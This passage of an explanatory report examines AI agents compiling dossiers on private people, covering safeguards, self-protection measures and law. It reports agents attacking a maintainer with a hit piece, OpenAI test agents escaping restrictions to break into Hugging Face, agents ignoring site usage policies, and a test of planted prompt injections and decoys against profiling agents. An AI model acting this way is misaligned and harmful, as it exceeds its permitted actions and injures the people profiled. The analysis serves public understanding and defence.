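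Classifiers that try to detect malicious intent can block more innocent users than malicious ones, because most people who look someone up mean no harm. If 1,000 out of a million such requests were malicious, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 900 malicious requests and 9,990 innocent ones. The company would then turn away about 11 innocent users for every malicious one. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever malicious requests are rare. A company might accept that ratio for questions about nerve agents, which few people need to ask, but it is harder to accept for questions about people, which nearly everyone asks.

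### Account monitoring

Account monitoring can detect patterns across many requests that no single request reveals. An operator who compiles dossiers on 1,000 unrelated people leaves an obvious pattern. A background-check company would leave a similar one, but so few customers operate at this scale that an AI company could ask them who they are and what the dossiers are for.

Someone looking for a former partner is much harder to spot than someone profiling many people. His account might contain one long investigation among months of recipes and work e-mails, much like the account of someone checking a new landlord. Monitoring therefore seems best suited to stopping mass profiling, and the most dangerous individual users may be the hardest to detect.

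Companies also tend to act after the fact. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese surveillance of critics, but the users had exposed themselves by asking ChatGPT for help with office work. Operators who revealed less would have been harder to find. An operator can also split the work between companies so that none of them has a complete record. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did this, though apparently not in order to hide.

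Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy. To notice that a user is investigating someone, a company must examine that user's conversations, which may contain the user's own secrets. Automated checks that refer only a few accounts to human reviewers reduce this intrusion but don't remove it.

### Restricting searches and actions

According to Sherman, Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker cited as the source of at least some of the home addresses. If xAI had excluded people-search sites from Grok's web search, Grok could have provided those addresses only by finding them elsewhere. This safeguard is appealingly simple because it doesn't depend on the model detecting a harmful request.

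The San Diego pipeline is a rough test of how much excluding data brokers from search tools would help. It used no data brokers, yet it still found 73% of the facts on the corrected lists. Much of IcebergExplorer's evidence came from university and academic sites, which search tools are unlikely to exclude. Both agents mostly found professional information, though, and home addresses may depend more on data brokers. Excluding data brokers might therefore protect the facts that matter most to someone hiding from a violent partner, while leaving most of a dossier intact.

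Exclusion also hinders the people it protects if they want an assistant to find their own listings so that they can ask for removal. It covers only the search tool that the AI company provides. An operator who builds an agent chooses its tools, and the agents on Soyjak Party were connected to collections of leaked data.

Companies can also restrict what an agent does with the information through the agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools and determines which actions it may take without approval. *K2-Horizon* recommends requiring a person to approve consequential actions and limiting the agent's access to files and code. It concludes that its results do not support leaving a model of any size in the family to work unattended.

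Such limits would help most with agents that cause harm their operators didn't intend, as may have happened in the attack on Shambaugh. They do little to stop an operator who wants a dossier, because agents rarely need approval to read a web page, and that same operator would be the one giving approval.

### Open-weight models

Account monitoring requires a company that controls access to the model, and so do classifiers unless the operator chooses to run one. An operator can run an open-weight model without such a company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers of these models cannot monitor their use, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Refusal training comes with the model, but users can remove it. The framework adds that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expertise, so their misuse will probably be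 concentrated among well-resourced groups. A police force could meet those requirements more easily than a jealous former partner.

Smaller models may be enough for some crimes, however. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether agents could run a romance scam, in which the scammer pretends to fall in love with someone and then asks for money. The researchers built imitation dating, social-networking and e-mail services and gave each of 19 models ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the agent e-mailed the victim requesting a bank transfer and giving payment details.

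*Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI agents got as far as requesting a bank transfer in 11% of scam attempts, all of them using open models. The safeguards of the leading closed models worked, and very small models were not capable enough, but some medium-sized open models were capable and did not refuse. A successful attempt cost about $0.20 in model use on average. Francis, Bright and Gallacher estimate that such models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

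The simulated victims were programmed to cooperate, so the study shows that the agents could carry out the steps but not that they would fool real people. The researchers also did not try to defeat the models' safeguards, and a determined criminal might get further. With only ten attempts per model, a model that would complete the scam a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing all ten, so the clean split between open and closed models is more convincing than the result for any one model.

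These results do not mean that closed models will refuse to write dossiers. A model can recognise a romance scam as fraud because it ends with a request for money under false pretences, but compiling a dossier need not involve any dishonest step. Closed models that might well have refused to run a scam carried out most of IcebergExplorer's requests. In 2024, they also collected professors' contact details for Kim and colleagues and wrote posts in the professors' names.

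Open-weight models can already do this work. The San Diego pipeline used only open-weight models, although IcebergExplorer found only about a fifth as many facts with Qwen3 as with Gemini. For now, many operators would have little reason to switch to an open-weight model, because commercial models rarely refuse when an agent divides up the task. If companies made their safeguards much stronger, more operators would have a reason to switch, and the benefit of those safeguards would depend on how many operators could run an open-weight agent themselves.

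### How much should assistants refuse?

Paleka and colleagues asked the volunteers who had read their own dossiers whether AI assistants should help to profile people. According to 爱范儿, 42% thought that assistants should usually refuse, 14% thought that they should usually help, and 44% chose neither. With 89 respondents, the 28-point gap between refusing and helping has a margin of error of about 14 points.

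The volunteers also answered as potential victims, because they had just seen what an agent could find out about them. Some had learned that their dossier contained a family secret or a damaging falsehood. People about to rent a room to a stranger might have answered differently.

One argument against broad refusal is that people have many legitimate reasons to look someone up, including journalism, due diligence and personal safety. Refusing all such requests would inconvenience honest users every day, while the most committed harassers could turn to open-weight models, data brokers or search engines. Journalists with small budgets might lose more than the governments and companies they investigate, which can afford human investigators.

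Broad refusal would also prevent people from checking what an agent can find out about them. Several volunteers in the study by Chen and colleagues were shocked by what the agent had inferred from sources they did not know about, and the researchers used its reports to help some of them get pages removed. A company could allow these checks by verifying users' identities, but it would then have to collect identity documents from people who are trying to reduce how much information companies hold about them.

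Daniel Paleka told CyberScoop that he doesn't generally think AI should limit its users, but that this is a case "where your freedom stops where the other person's freedom [begins]". The person in the dossier isn't part of the conversation and hasn't agreed to any of it. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in the same article that many people have good reasons to use a pseudonym, and that they should not all have to become experts in avoiding a dedicated adversary.

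A refusal may be enough to make an angry person give up, because many harassers are not determined enough to find another way. This is a reason to refuse the most dangerous requests, but not every request to research an individual. Few users need a chatbot to tell them where a private person lives, who that person's children are or which café they visit on Saturdays, and the possible harm is severe. Far more people need to know whether a builder has been sued. A rule that separated these two kinds of request would still fail some people, such as someone trying to find a lost relative, but far fewer than a ban on researching individuals would.

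### Testing before release

爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to prioritize preventing the misuse of their models for intrusive investigations of ordinary people. They propose that companies assess this risk before releasing a model, as they do its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

A useful test would have to measure both what a model can find and which searches it will refuse. The first part could follow the design of the contest with private investigators, with consenting volunteers, questions set in advance and a record of the cost per correct answer. Gemini's results suggest that, for the second part, companies should test the model inside an agent as well as in their own products. The test should also include legitimate requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

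A public test set of intrusive questions with correct answers would itself be a collection of dossiers, and future models might learn the answers during training. Using invented people would avoid both problems, but testers would have to create a convincing set of web pages for each one. An independent evaluator could instead ask every company's models the same questions about a private group of volunteers. The volunteers would need to be able to withdraw, and the evaluator would have to replace them as their lives changed.

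It is less obvious what a company should do if tests show that a model is good at finding people's secrets. The model would be using the same skills as any good research assistant, such as reading many pages, connecting facts and checking a guess against other sources, and the company could hardly remove them without making the model worse at research in general. The test result would be more useful for deciding which safeguards the model needs than whether to release it. The exception is an open-weight model, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

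## Can people and websites make a person harder to profile?

People can protect themselves by removing or disguising information about them online, and websites can make that information harder to collect. These measures can help whichever model an agent runs on, because they limit what it can find. Barnett writes that the work of protecting personal information falls on individuals because little comprehensive privacy legislation protects them.

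### Deleting accounts and separating identities

Deletion works best when a fact appears on only one site. If a forgotten account is the only place that shows where someone used to live, deleting it may stop an agent from finding out. If archives or other sites have copies, the person has to find those too. Chen and colleagues used their agent's reports to help several volunteers send erasure requests to the original publishers, and the publishers' pages and later copies came down, but they don't give a success rate.

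Some of the volunteers also removed links between their accounts. This makes sense, because the agent had found one volunteer's hobby account through a link on a personal homepage. But the researchers do not report profiling anyone a second time, so it is unclear whether this helped.

People who want an anonymous account can keep it separate from the start. *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts* recommends sharing few personal details and avoiding patterns such as posting only during waking hours in one's own time zone. In a test on film fans by Lermen and colleagues, their pipeline rarely matched users who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their history, which suggests that separation can work.

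Keeping accounts separate is difficult over time. If each post had a 0.1% chance of containing a detail that connects two accounts, 100 posts would give about a 10% chance of a connection and 1,000 posts about 63%. Separation can stop an investigation of a short-lived account on a narrow subject, but for an account that someone has used for years, it probably only makes the investigation harder.

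### Opting out of people-search sites

To opt out of a people-search site, a person usually has to find their listing and send a form or an e-mail. Each site has its own procedure, and some hide it well. Removal services do this for customers, and most charge about $20 to $300 a year.

*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested four services that remove personally identifiable information (PII). The researchers gave each of 71 people in the United States a subscription to one service. After 30 days, the services had removed an average of 48.2% of the records they had found for each person.

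Many of those records were about somebody else. When 25 participants checked the records found for them, they recognised themselves in 41.1%, said that 30.7% belonged to other people and could not judge the rest. Out of 100 records found, between 41 and 69 would therefore be about the customer. If the services removed these at the same rate as records about other people, they would remove 20 to 33 records about the customer.

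The removal rate may be too high, because the researchers counted a record as removed if the service reported finding nothing. But it could instead be too low, because some requests were still in progress after 30 days. He et al. also cite an earlier test in which services removed 35% of records and people who opted out by hand removed 70%, so manual opt-outs may be worth the effort.

Removed data can reappear because brokers keep collecting new records, so opting out once isn't enough. A 30-day study is too short to show how soon the data reappears.

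Partial removal is also less useful against an agent than against a person. Suppose ten sites list someone's address and each opt-out has an independent 70% chance of success. On average, three listings would remain, and the chance of removing all ten would be under 3%. A stalker searching by hand might try two sites, find nothing and give up, but an agent can check all ten for very little money.

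Data-removal services also miss many brokers. Ten services together covered 1,759 of the roughly 5,000 data brokers in operation, and only ten brokers were on every service's list. He et al. think the lists include a fair share of the brokers that accept opt-outs. Customers also have to give a service their name, e-mail address and at least their city, which creates another collection of personal data. The chief executive of one service, Onerep, had ties to several people-search sites.

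Opting out may be getting harder. Kanary's *Poisoning the Well* reports that data collectors are refusing more removal requests, and that some now call themselves identity-verification or fraud-detection companies to get around new rules. Kanary, one of the four services in the study, says it has sent over five million removal requests, so it should be able to notice such a change. But the article also promotes decoys as an addition to opting out, which gives the company a reason to stress the refusals.

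Opting out of data brokers seems most worthwhile for someone hiding a home address from a particular person. It makes the address harder to find and occasionally prevents that person from finding it. It does little to limit the rest of a dossier, since the San Diego pipeline worked well without data brokers.

### What other people publish

One volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues had thought his home address was nowhere online. It was inferred from his family's e-mail domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name, and which no removal service would have checked for an address.

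Schools and employers also publish personal information, and people can't always refuse. In the social media case that Chen and colleagues analysed, a student said their university's official account published articles about competition winners with their photograph, class and major. The student objected, but a teacher gave them a pep talk and the university published the articles anyway. A name and a region were then enough to find the articles. Many commenters wanted schools to ask for consent and let students review such articles first.

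A careful person whose relatives share a lot online may therefore be easier to profile than a careless person whose relatives are offline. Asking a cousin to take down a photograph can work, but only if the person knows it exists. Self-investigation helps find such photographs, though it also requires running an agent on the person's relatives.

### Planting false details

A person who can't remove true information might try to hide it among false details. Paleka and colleagues tested this on one volunteer, according to 爱范儿. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social platforms, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. They chose reversible changes that other people were unlikely to notice.

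The agent compared sources and wrote in the dossier that the target was engaging in deliberate light obfuscation. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy that slowed the agent, which spent about 5% more of its budget on checking. The operator also learned from the decoys that the target was trying to hide something.

Evidence from one volunteer and a handful of small changes is too limited to show that decoys never work. Agents that attack computer networks have been easier to fool. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), defenders planted fake passwords and keys for an attacking agent to find. The agent reported planted values as genuine in 30 of 110 runs. It became suspicious mainly when something failed a consistency check, such as a password that didn't work. In ten runs it called an item a decoy or trap, but in five of those it still reported a planted value as genuine.

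In a security vendor's tests, deceptive text and decoys cut the success of AI attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive (Townsend, 2026, *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*). The same increase would raise the price of a $100 dossier to $2,300, slightly more than the estimated price of one compiled by a human investigator.

A private person is unlikely to achieve this. A network's owner controls almost everything an intruder sees there, but the volunteer's real birth year and internship dates had presumably left traces on pages the researchers had not changed. Decoys should work better for facts that few sources record. They may also work better on an anonymous account, where there may be nothing to contradict a false home town.

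But facts with few sources are often the sensitive ones, and a false version can be harmful too. Someone who reads the dossier could take an invented girlfriend as a sign of an affair. The available evidence suggests that a few subtle decoys do little to protect a person with a long public trail.

### Planting instructions for the agent

A person can also put text meant for the agent on a web page. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds from earlier research, an instruction to ignore the task and fabricated personal data for the model to extract. They tested each separately and both together on four models running inside IcebergExplorer.

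Ten of the twelve combinations had no effect. The other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked 0.23% of the time. That rate matches one success in 427 attempts, the number of page extractions in the researchers' test of defensive system prompts. Even this may have been luck, because they counted any answer in the wrong format as a success for the defence.

Planted instructions currently do little, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the way the agent splits its work into procedural steps. They used existing text, however, and wording designed for this agent might work better. The agent's designer could then add a filter, and the person who planted the text would have no way of knowing that it had stopped working.

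### Rewriting posts

Using AI to edit a post before publishing it is more promising. The writer asks a language model to guess details such as their age, city and job from a draft, changes the phrases that gave them away, and repeats this until the guesses become vague. The Melbourne blogger, for example, could write "a slow junction" instead of mentioning a hook turn, and leave out *Twin Peaks*. Staab and colleagues, who had shown that models can infer such details, later built a system that works this way. It protected writers better than commercial anonymization software and kept the text more useful.

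Removing obvious identifiers is not enough to keep a person anonymous. Lermen and colleagues' agent named some of the scientists in Anthropic's redacted interviews because descriptions of their research pointed to published papers. To prevent this, Anthropic would have had to remove the research itself, which was much of what made the interviews interesting. Someone asking for advice about a rare illness has the same problem, because they need to describe the illness and that description can help identify them.

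Rewriting also can't change old posts that others have already copied. Because it protects each post separately, two posts that are vague on their own may still identify the writer when combined. Rewriting can stop an agent from learning much from an occasional post, but for a frequent writer it mostly makes profiling take more work.

### AI features on the platforms themselves

Some platforms make profiling easier by offering an AI assistant that will do it. Chen and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of ten platforms by their count, though their table lists eleven. They also asked each platform's AI for a profile ten times, each time giving it only a username chosen at random from that platform.

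| Finding | Platforms, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The AI produced profiles of users | 9 |
| Its answers included identifying information | 9 |
| The platform states that it uses people's data to train or run AI | 5 |
| It has a public privacy policy for AI | 7 |
| It offers some kind of opt-out | 11 |
| It lets users view or delete their history | 8 |

Eight of the nine produced profiles when asked directly, and Weibo's did so indirectly. Reddit's and WeChat's AI features declined, so a platform can evidently offer an assistant without letting it profile users. But the test made only ten requests per platform, and the companies may have changed their products since.

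Every platform had an opt-out, yet most would still profile their users for a stranger. Citing *Beyond Data Privacy*, Chen and colleagues say that many privacy modes and deletion options are largely symbolic, partly because companies keep conversations for security or auditing. Only Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, told them it planned further action.

A platform that switches off profiling in its own assistant stops the most casual snooping but does little against an outside agent that can read the same posts.

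### Limits on automated collection

Simon Lermen, who worked on both the deanonymization study and the one with private investigators, suggests that platforms should restrict scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. One way is a rate limit, which caps how many pages a visitor can open in a given time.

Rate limits affect the two main kinds of investigation very differently. For the Hacker News test, Lermen and colleagues needed a pool of 89,000 candidates. If a site let each account view 100 profiles a day, one account would need 890 days to collect that many. An operator with 100 fake accounts could finish in nine days, but would have to create the accounts and keep the site from noticing them.

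A dossier on one person needs far fewer pages than mass matching does. In its second test, IcebergExplorer returned about nine source addresses per volunteer. Even if it had opened ten times as many pages, they would have been spread over many websites, so no single site would have seen much traffic. When a page failed to load, the agent waited a minute and tried again, up to five times. Rate limits therefore hinder mass matching considerably but do little to protect one chosen target.

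Sites can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Chen and colleagues say they respected these files, and their agent still produced its profiles. Stricter instructions would have stopped it, but a malicious operator can ignore them. Agents sometimes break such rules even to get harmless data. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found agents using aggressive methods to reach public information, sometimes violating explicit usage policies.

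A login wall is stronger because an agent without an account cannot read the pages behind it. But the agent's operator can open an account, so the wall works best if the site also limits what it shows each account. Restricting posts to approved friends protects those posts much better, unless the person searching is one of the friends.

All of these limits create problems for other people. A site that blocks every automated visitor disappears from search results, and one that makes exceptions for large search engines puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. Public archives lose their copies of pages that later vanish, including evidence of threats. Researchers also lose access to data they use to study abuse. Open Measures discovered the AI doxxing tools by monitoring forums, and Cable and colleagues relied partly on data from a Portuguese web archive. Agents had been using that archive's page-saving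 feature to send requests to other sites, so an archive can help agents get around a block while also recording who did so.

### Removing metadata, links and published dossiers

Some changes would have much smaller drawbacks. A website can automatically delete the hidden camera and author data from every file people upload. This completely stops that data from leaking through the site, although journalists sometimes need it to check whether a photograph is genuine.

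Chen and colleagues also suggest that websites link a person's profiles only with permission, and that award announcements use initials when a full name isn't necessary, but they did not test either idea. Initials would defeat a search for the winner's name, but many winners want employers to find the announcement, so it would be better to let winners choose than to require initials. Each connection that such measures remove probably makes a dossier a little harder to compile, and occasionally it is the only connection available.

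A platform can take down a published dossier, which can greatly reduce how many people see it, especially if this happens before others copy it. In *Doxxing Safety Part II*, Barnett (2026) advises victims to log where and when each incident happened, what was done and who seemed responsible, which may help if the police become involved. Victims should make this record before asking for a takedown, because the page may be their best evidence.

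A takedown comes after the investigation, so it can't prevent the investigation or make it harder. It also can't erase the copies that harassers have saved, and it doesn't help against a blackmailer who keeps the dossier private.

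## What does the law forbid, and whom does it hold responsible?

Compiling a dossier on a private person can be illegal in the European Union even if nobody else sees it. In the United States it is usually legal, and the law mostly applies when someone publishes the information, threatens the person or stalks them.

### Compiling a dossier in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if it is already public. Anyone who collects it needs one of six legal grounds. An operator profiling strangers would usually have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing the operator's reasons against the profiled person's rights. The operator must also normally tell the person about the file within a month, and the person can object, correct errors or ask for deletion. A landlord checking that a tenant's employer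 exists could probably satisfy these rules, but someone secretly profiling 1,000 strangers almost certainly could not.

The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. In 2022, the CJEU held that these rules also cover facts that reveal such things indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. A partner's name in a declaration could reveal the official's sexual orientation. The ruling matters for agents because their most intrusive findings are often inferences. The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but someone who posts two harmless facts has arguably not published the conclusion an agent draws from them.

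The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The CJEU reads this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it denied the exemption to a Swedish church worker who had described her colleagues on a public website, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Neither case involved someone who researched one person and kept the results private, so a jealous former partner who did that might still be exempt. He would lose the exemption if he published the file. The exemption would not protect the company whose tool he used, because under the regulation's preamble the rules still apply to those who provide the means for household processing.

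Clearview AI built its face-search collection by copying photographs from public web pages. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator complained that earlier penalties had not changed the company's conduct and said it would look into holding the directors personally liable. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. The Act has no similar ban on compiling dossiers from text.

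### Compiling a dossier in the United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but Congress has regulated particular kinds of record. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs reports that companies use to decide on credit, jobs or housing, and gives people a right to dispute errors. A background-check company that used an agent would probably have to follow this law, but a curious neighbour would not. In 1994, responding to cases such as the murder of Rebecca Schaeffer, Congress restricted what motor vehicle departments may disclose. Many states have broader privacy laws, but these typically exempt publicly available information.

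Reading public pages is also hard to treat as hacking. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the federal hacking law, although a website may still sue over its terms of service. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for regulating autonomous systems, notes that Executive Order 14409 directs enforcement against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. The order could apply to someone whose agent breaks into an account, but most of what IcebergExplorer read was public.

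Sherman argues that a public record in a filing cabinet is very different from one that a broker has digitised, linked to a name and put on sale. Sherman thinks AI companies are unlikely to support restrictions on this practice because they have lobbied to keep their right to scrape public data for training.

### California's deletion platform

California has gone furthest in restricting data brokers. Its Delete Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends a resident's single request to every registered broker. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, explains that the platform turns the resident's details into hashes, strings of characters that are always the same for the same input. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the hashes, compare them with their own records and delete any matches within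 45 days. If a broker has only an old e-mail address for someone, a request with just the new one will probably not match, so entering several details helps.

According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, a broker that obtains someone's information again after deleting it through the platform must delete it in the next cycle and may not sell or share new information about that person in the meantime.

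In June 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) reported 300,000 sign-ups for California's data deletion platform and 581 registered brokers. By about August, more than 450,000 people had submitted requests, according to the law firm Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. That is only a little over 1% of Californians. The registry had passed 600 brokers by July. Roughly 5,000 are thought to operate in total, though some of them may not hold data on Californians.

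A broker that fails to process requests faces a fine of $200 a day for each consumer. A broker that ignored 450,000 requests for one day could in theory be fined $90 million. Actual penalties can be far smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company that registered late was fined $36,400, which equals 182 days at the $200 daily rate for failing to register. Clym, a compliance vendor, says about 30% of brokers were processing requests in the first week. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because brokers need to open the platform only once every 45 days.

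The biggest gap is that California's definition of personal information excludes much publicly available information, including many government records, so a broker may be able to keep an address it took from a property register. Brokers that refuse a request must report which exemption they used.

In California, businesses currently have to delete only the data they collected from the consumer. A law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 will require them to delete data they obtained from third parties as well, starting on 1 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). Three other states regulate data brokers, but only California lets people reach all of its registered brokers with one request, according to Mondaq.

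### Protecting the addresses of judges and officials

Some officials have stronger protection than private people. In 2020, a gunman who had compiled a dossier on the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home in New Jersey, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that year. In 2022, Congress passed a similar act that lets federal judges demand that websites remove their home addresses and bars data brokers from selling those addresses. New Jersey's law also covers prosecutors and police officers. Companies sued under it have challenged it on free-speech grounds.

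Many states let victims of stalking and domestic violence use a substitute address in official records. This can keep a new address out of those records, but it can't remove an address from places it has already spread.

### Publishing and threatening

More laws apply once someone publishes the information, but most depend on the publisher's purpose.

| Law | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
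| US federal law on restricted personal information | Publishing details such as home addresses to threaten people or encourage violence against them | Protects federal officials, jurors, witnesses and a few other groups |
| Illinois Civil Liability for Doxing Act | Publishing personal details with intent that they be used to harm or harass someone, while knowing or recklessly ignoring that the person is likely to suffer death, injury or stalking | The victim must sue and prove harm |
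| German Criminal Code, section 126a | Spreading personal data in a way that could expose someone to a serious crime | The circumstances must show that this was the aim |
| Dutch Criminal Code, article 285d | Obtaining or sharing identifying data to frighten someone, cause serious nuisance or obstruct their work | Prosecutors must prove the purpose |

The Dutch offence is unusual because it covers obtaining the data. Police could therefore act against a harasser who had compiled a dossier but not yet published it, if they could prove what it was for. A 2024 EU directive requires nearly all member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish someone's personal data online in order to incite others to harm them.

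The law on blackmail is simpler. Demanding money for silence is a crime in both the US and Europe, even if the secret is true, the blackmailer found it lawfully and publishing it would be legal. One US federal offence is sending a threat to someone's reputation across state or national borders to extort money or anything else of value. It carries a maximum sentence of two years and applies whether or not the victim pays.

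A harasser who demands nothing may still be guilty of stalking. The US federal offence requires a course of conduct of at least two acts and an intent such as harassing or intimidating the victim. The conduct must also cause fear, or cause or be likely to cause serious distress. Research that the victim never discovers is hard to fit into this definition.

### False statements by AI systems

A person harmed by a false statement in a dossier may be able to sue for defamation. In the United States, a private person must generally show that whoever made the statement was at least careless. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The court also found that the host had not shown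 that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements from its AI, but they settled in August 2025 without a ruling on whether Meta was liable.

A German court took a stricter view in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies and making connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly responsible because the summaries were Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages.

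This is the same kind of error as attributing a stranger's conviction to the wrong man. Under the Munich court's reasoning, an AI company could be liable for a false connection in a dossier its product wrote, even if every cited page was accurate. But the ruling is only a temporary injunction from a regional court. The publishers could also see the summaries, whereas people rarely see dossiers about themselves. Europeans who do find one have a right under the GDPR to have errors corrected without proving damage to their reputation.

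### The dispute over naming immigration officers

Doxxing laws restrict the publication of true information, which the First Amendment strongly protects. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned an award of damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. Under that ruling, the government can rarely punish a newspaper for publishing truthful information about a matter of public significance if the newspaper obtained it lawfully.

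The dispute over the masks many US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have worn during raids illustrates the difficulty. NC Criminal Law's *Federal Court Enjoins California’s Law* (2026) explains that supporters think masks protect officers from doxxing and harassment, while opponents think they make misconduct harder to punish. A federal court stopped California's mask ban from applying to federal officers, and in April 2026 an appeals court temporarily blocked a state law requiring them to identify themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *California ICE Identification Law Blocked During Full Appeal* (2026).

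Federal officials have described filming officers and posting the footage as doxxing. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) points out that seven federal appeals courts recognise a right to record police working in public, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on this. ACLU of Northern California's *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users* argues that people may also publish officers' names and badge numbers, including anonymously.

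The Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, a bill in Congress, would make it a crime to publish a federal official's name with intent to obstruct law or immigration enforcement. The existing federal offence covers home addresses and personal phone numbers but not names. Chauvin (2026), in *The Unconstitutional Attempt to Criminalize Naming ICE Agents*, concludes that the bill would violate the First Amendment.

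Officials have also tried to act through technology companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the makers of an app for reporting ICE sightings and the organiser of a similar Facebook group for the Chicago area. In April 2026, a judge found that the government had probably violated their First Amendment rights by getting Apple to remove the app and Facebook to disable the group. The judge's preliminary injunction bars officials from pressuring Facebook to suppress the group.

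A Los Angeles jury reached a different result when the conduct went beyond publishing. It convicted two women of stalking but acquitted them of conspiring to publish protected information, according to ABC7's *2 women found guilty of following ICE agent home from DTLA*. The women had followed an ICE officer home, livestreamed the pursuit and shouted to neighbours that he worked for ICE. The U.S. Department of Justice says they also gave viewers directions.

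A law could try to keep an officer's home address private without hiding the officer's name. Such a law protects officers less when AI agents can compile dossiers cheaply, because anyone who learns the name can have an agent look for the address. If courts responded by protecting names as well, people would find it harder to complain about a particular officer.

Governments collect names too. Lawfare describes plans for an official list of people who protest against ICE, and argues that the law treats such a list differently from citizens publishing officers' names. *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE is introducing AI software to protect its staff from doxxing. One ICE official feared that the agency would use the software to find whistleblowers.

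### When an agent acts without instructions

An operator who orders a dossier and uses it to threaten someone is responsible for the threat, much as if they had used a search engine. Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.

Many crimes require intent or knowledge. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* discusses how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is an offence if a person intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI hadn't authorised the break-in and apparently hadn't expected it, and the law doesn't treat an agent as a person who can commit a crime. An operator whose agent hacked an account while researching someone could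 avoid liability for the same reasons.

Civil claims often require less than criminal charges do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

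By that standard, Scott Shambaugh would have a plausible claim against the operator of the agent that attacked him, because the operator had told the agent to respond without asking and kept it running for six days after the attack. A claim against the model's developer would be harder, because the developer chose neither the task nor the agent's instructions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Even if it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It might help someone in Shambaugh's position, but it probably wouldn't cover a dossier that an operator ordered, since that is hardly an unintended action.

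In 2025 the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, its proposal for a liability law specific to AI. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. But they do not cover an invasion of privacy by itself, so someone who suffered only embarrassment or a lost job because of a dossier would need another legal basis for a claim.

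The US and the EU also have different rules for websites that host a published dossier. US law generally protects them from liability for what their users post, though it is less clear whether it protects an AI company from claims over what its own model writes. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that such a marketplace must check advertisements for sensitive personal data before publishing them. If the same duty applied to social networks, they would have to check an enormous number of ordinary posts.

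### Tracing an agent to its operator

A victim can't sue an operator without knowing who the operator is. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls such attacks "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". He found some clues to the anonymous operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt.

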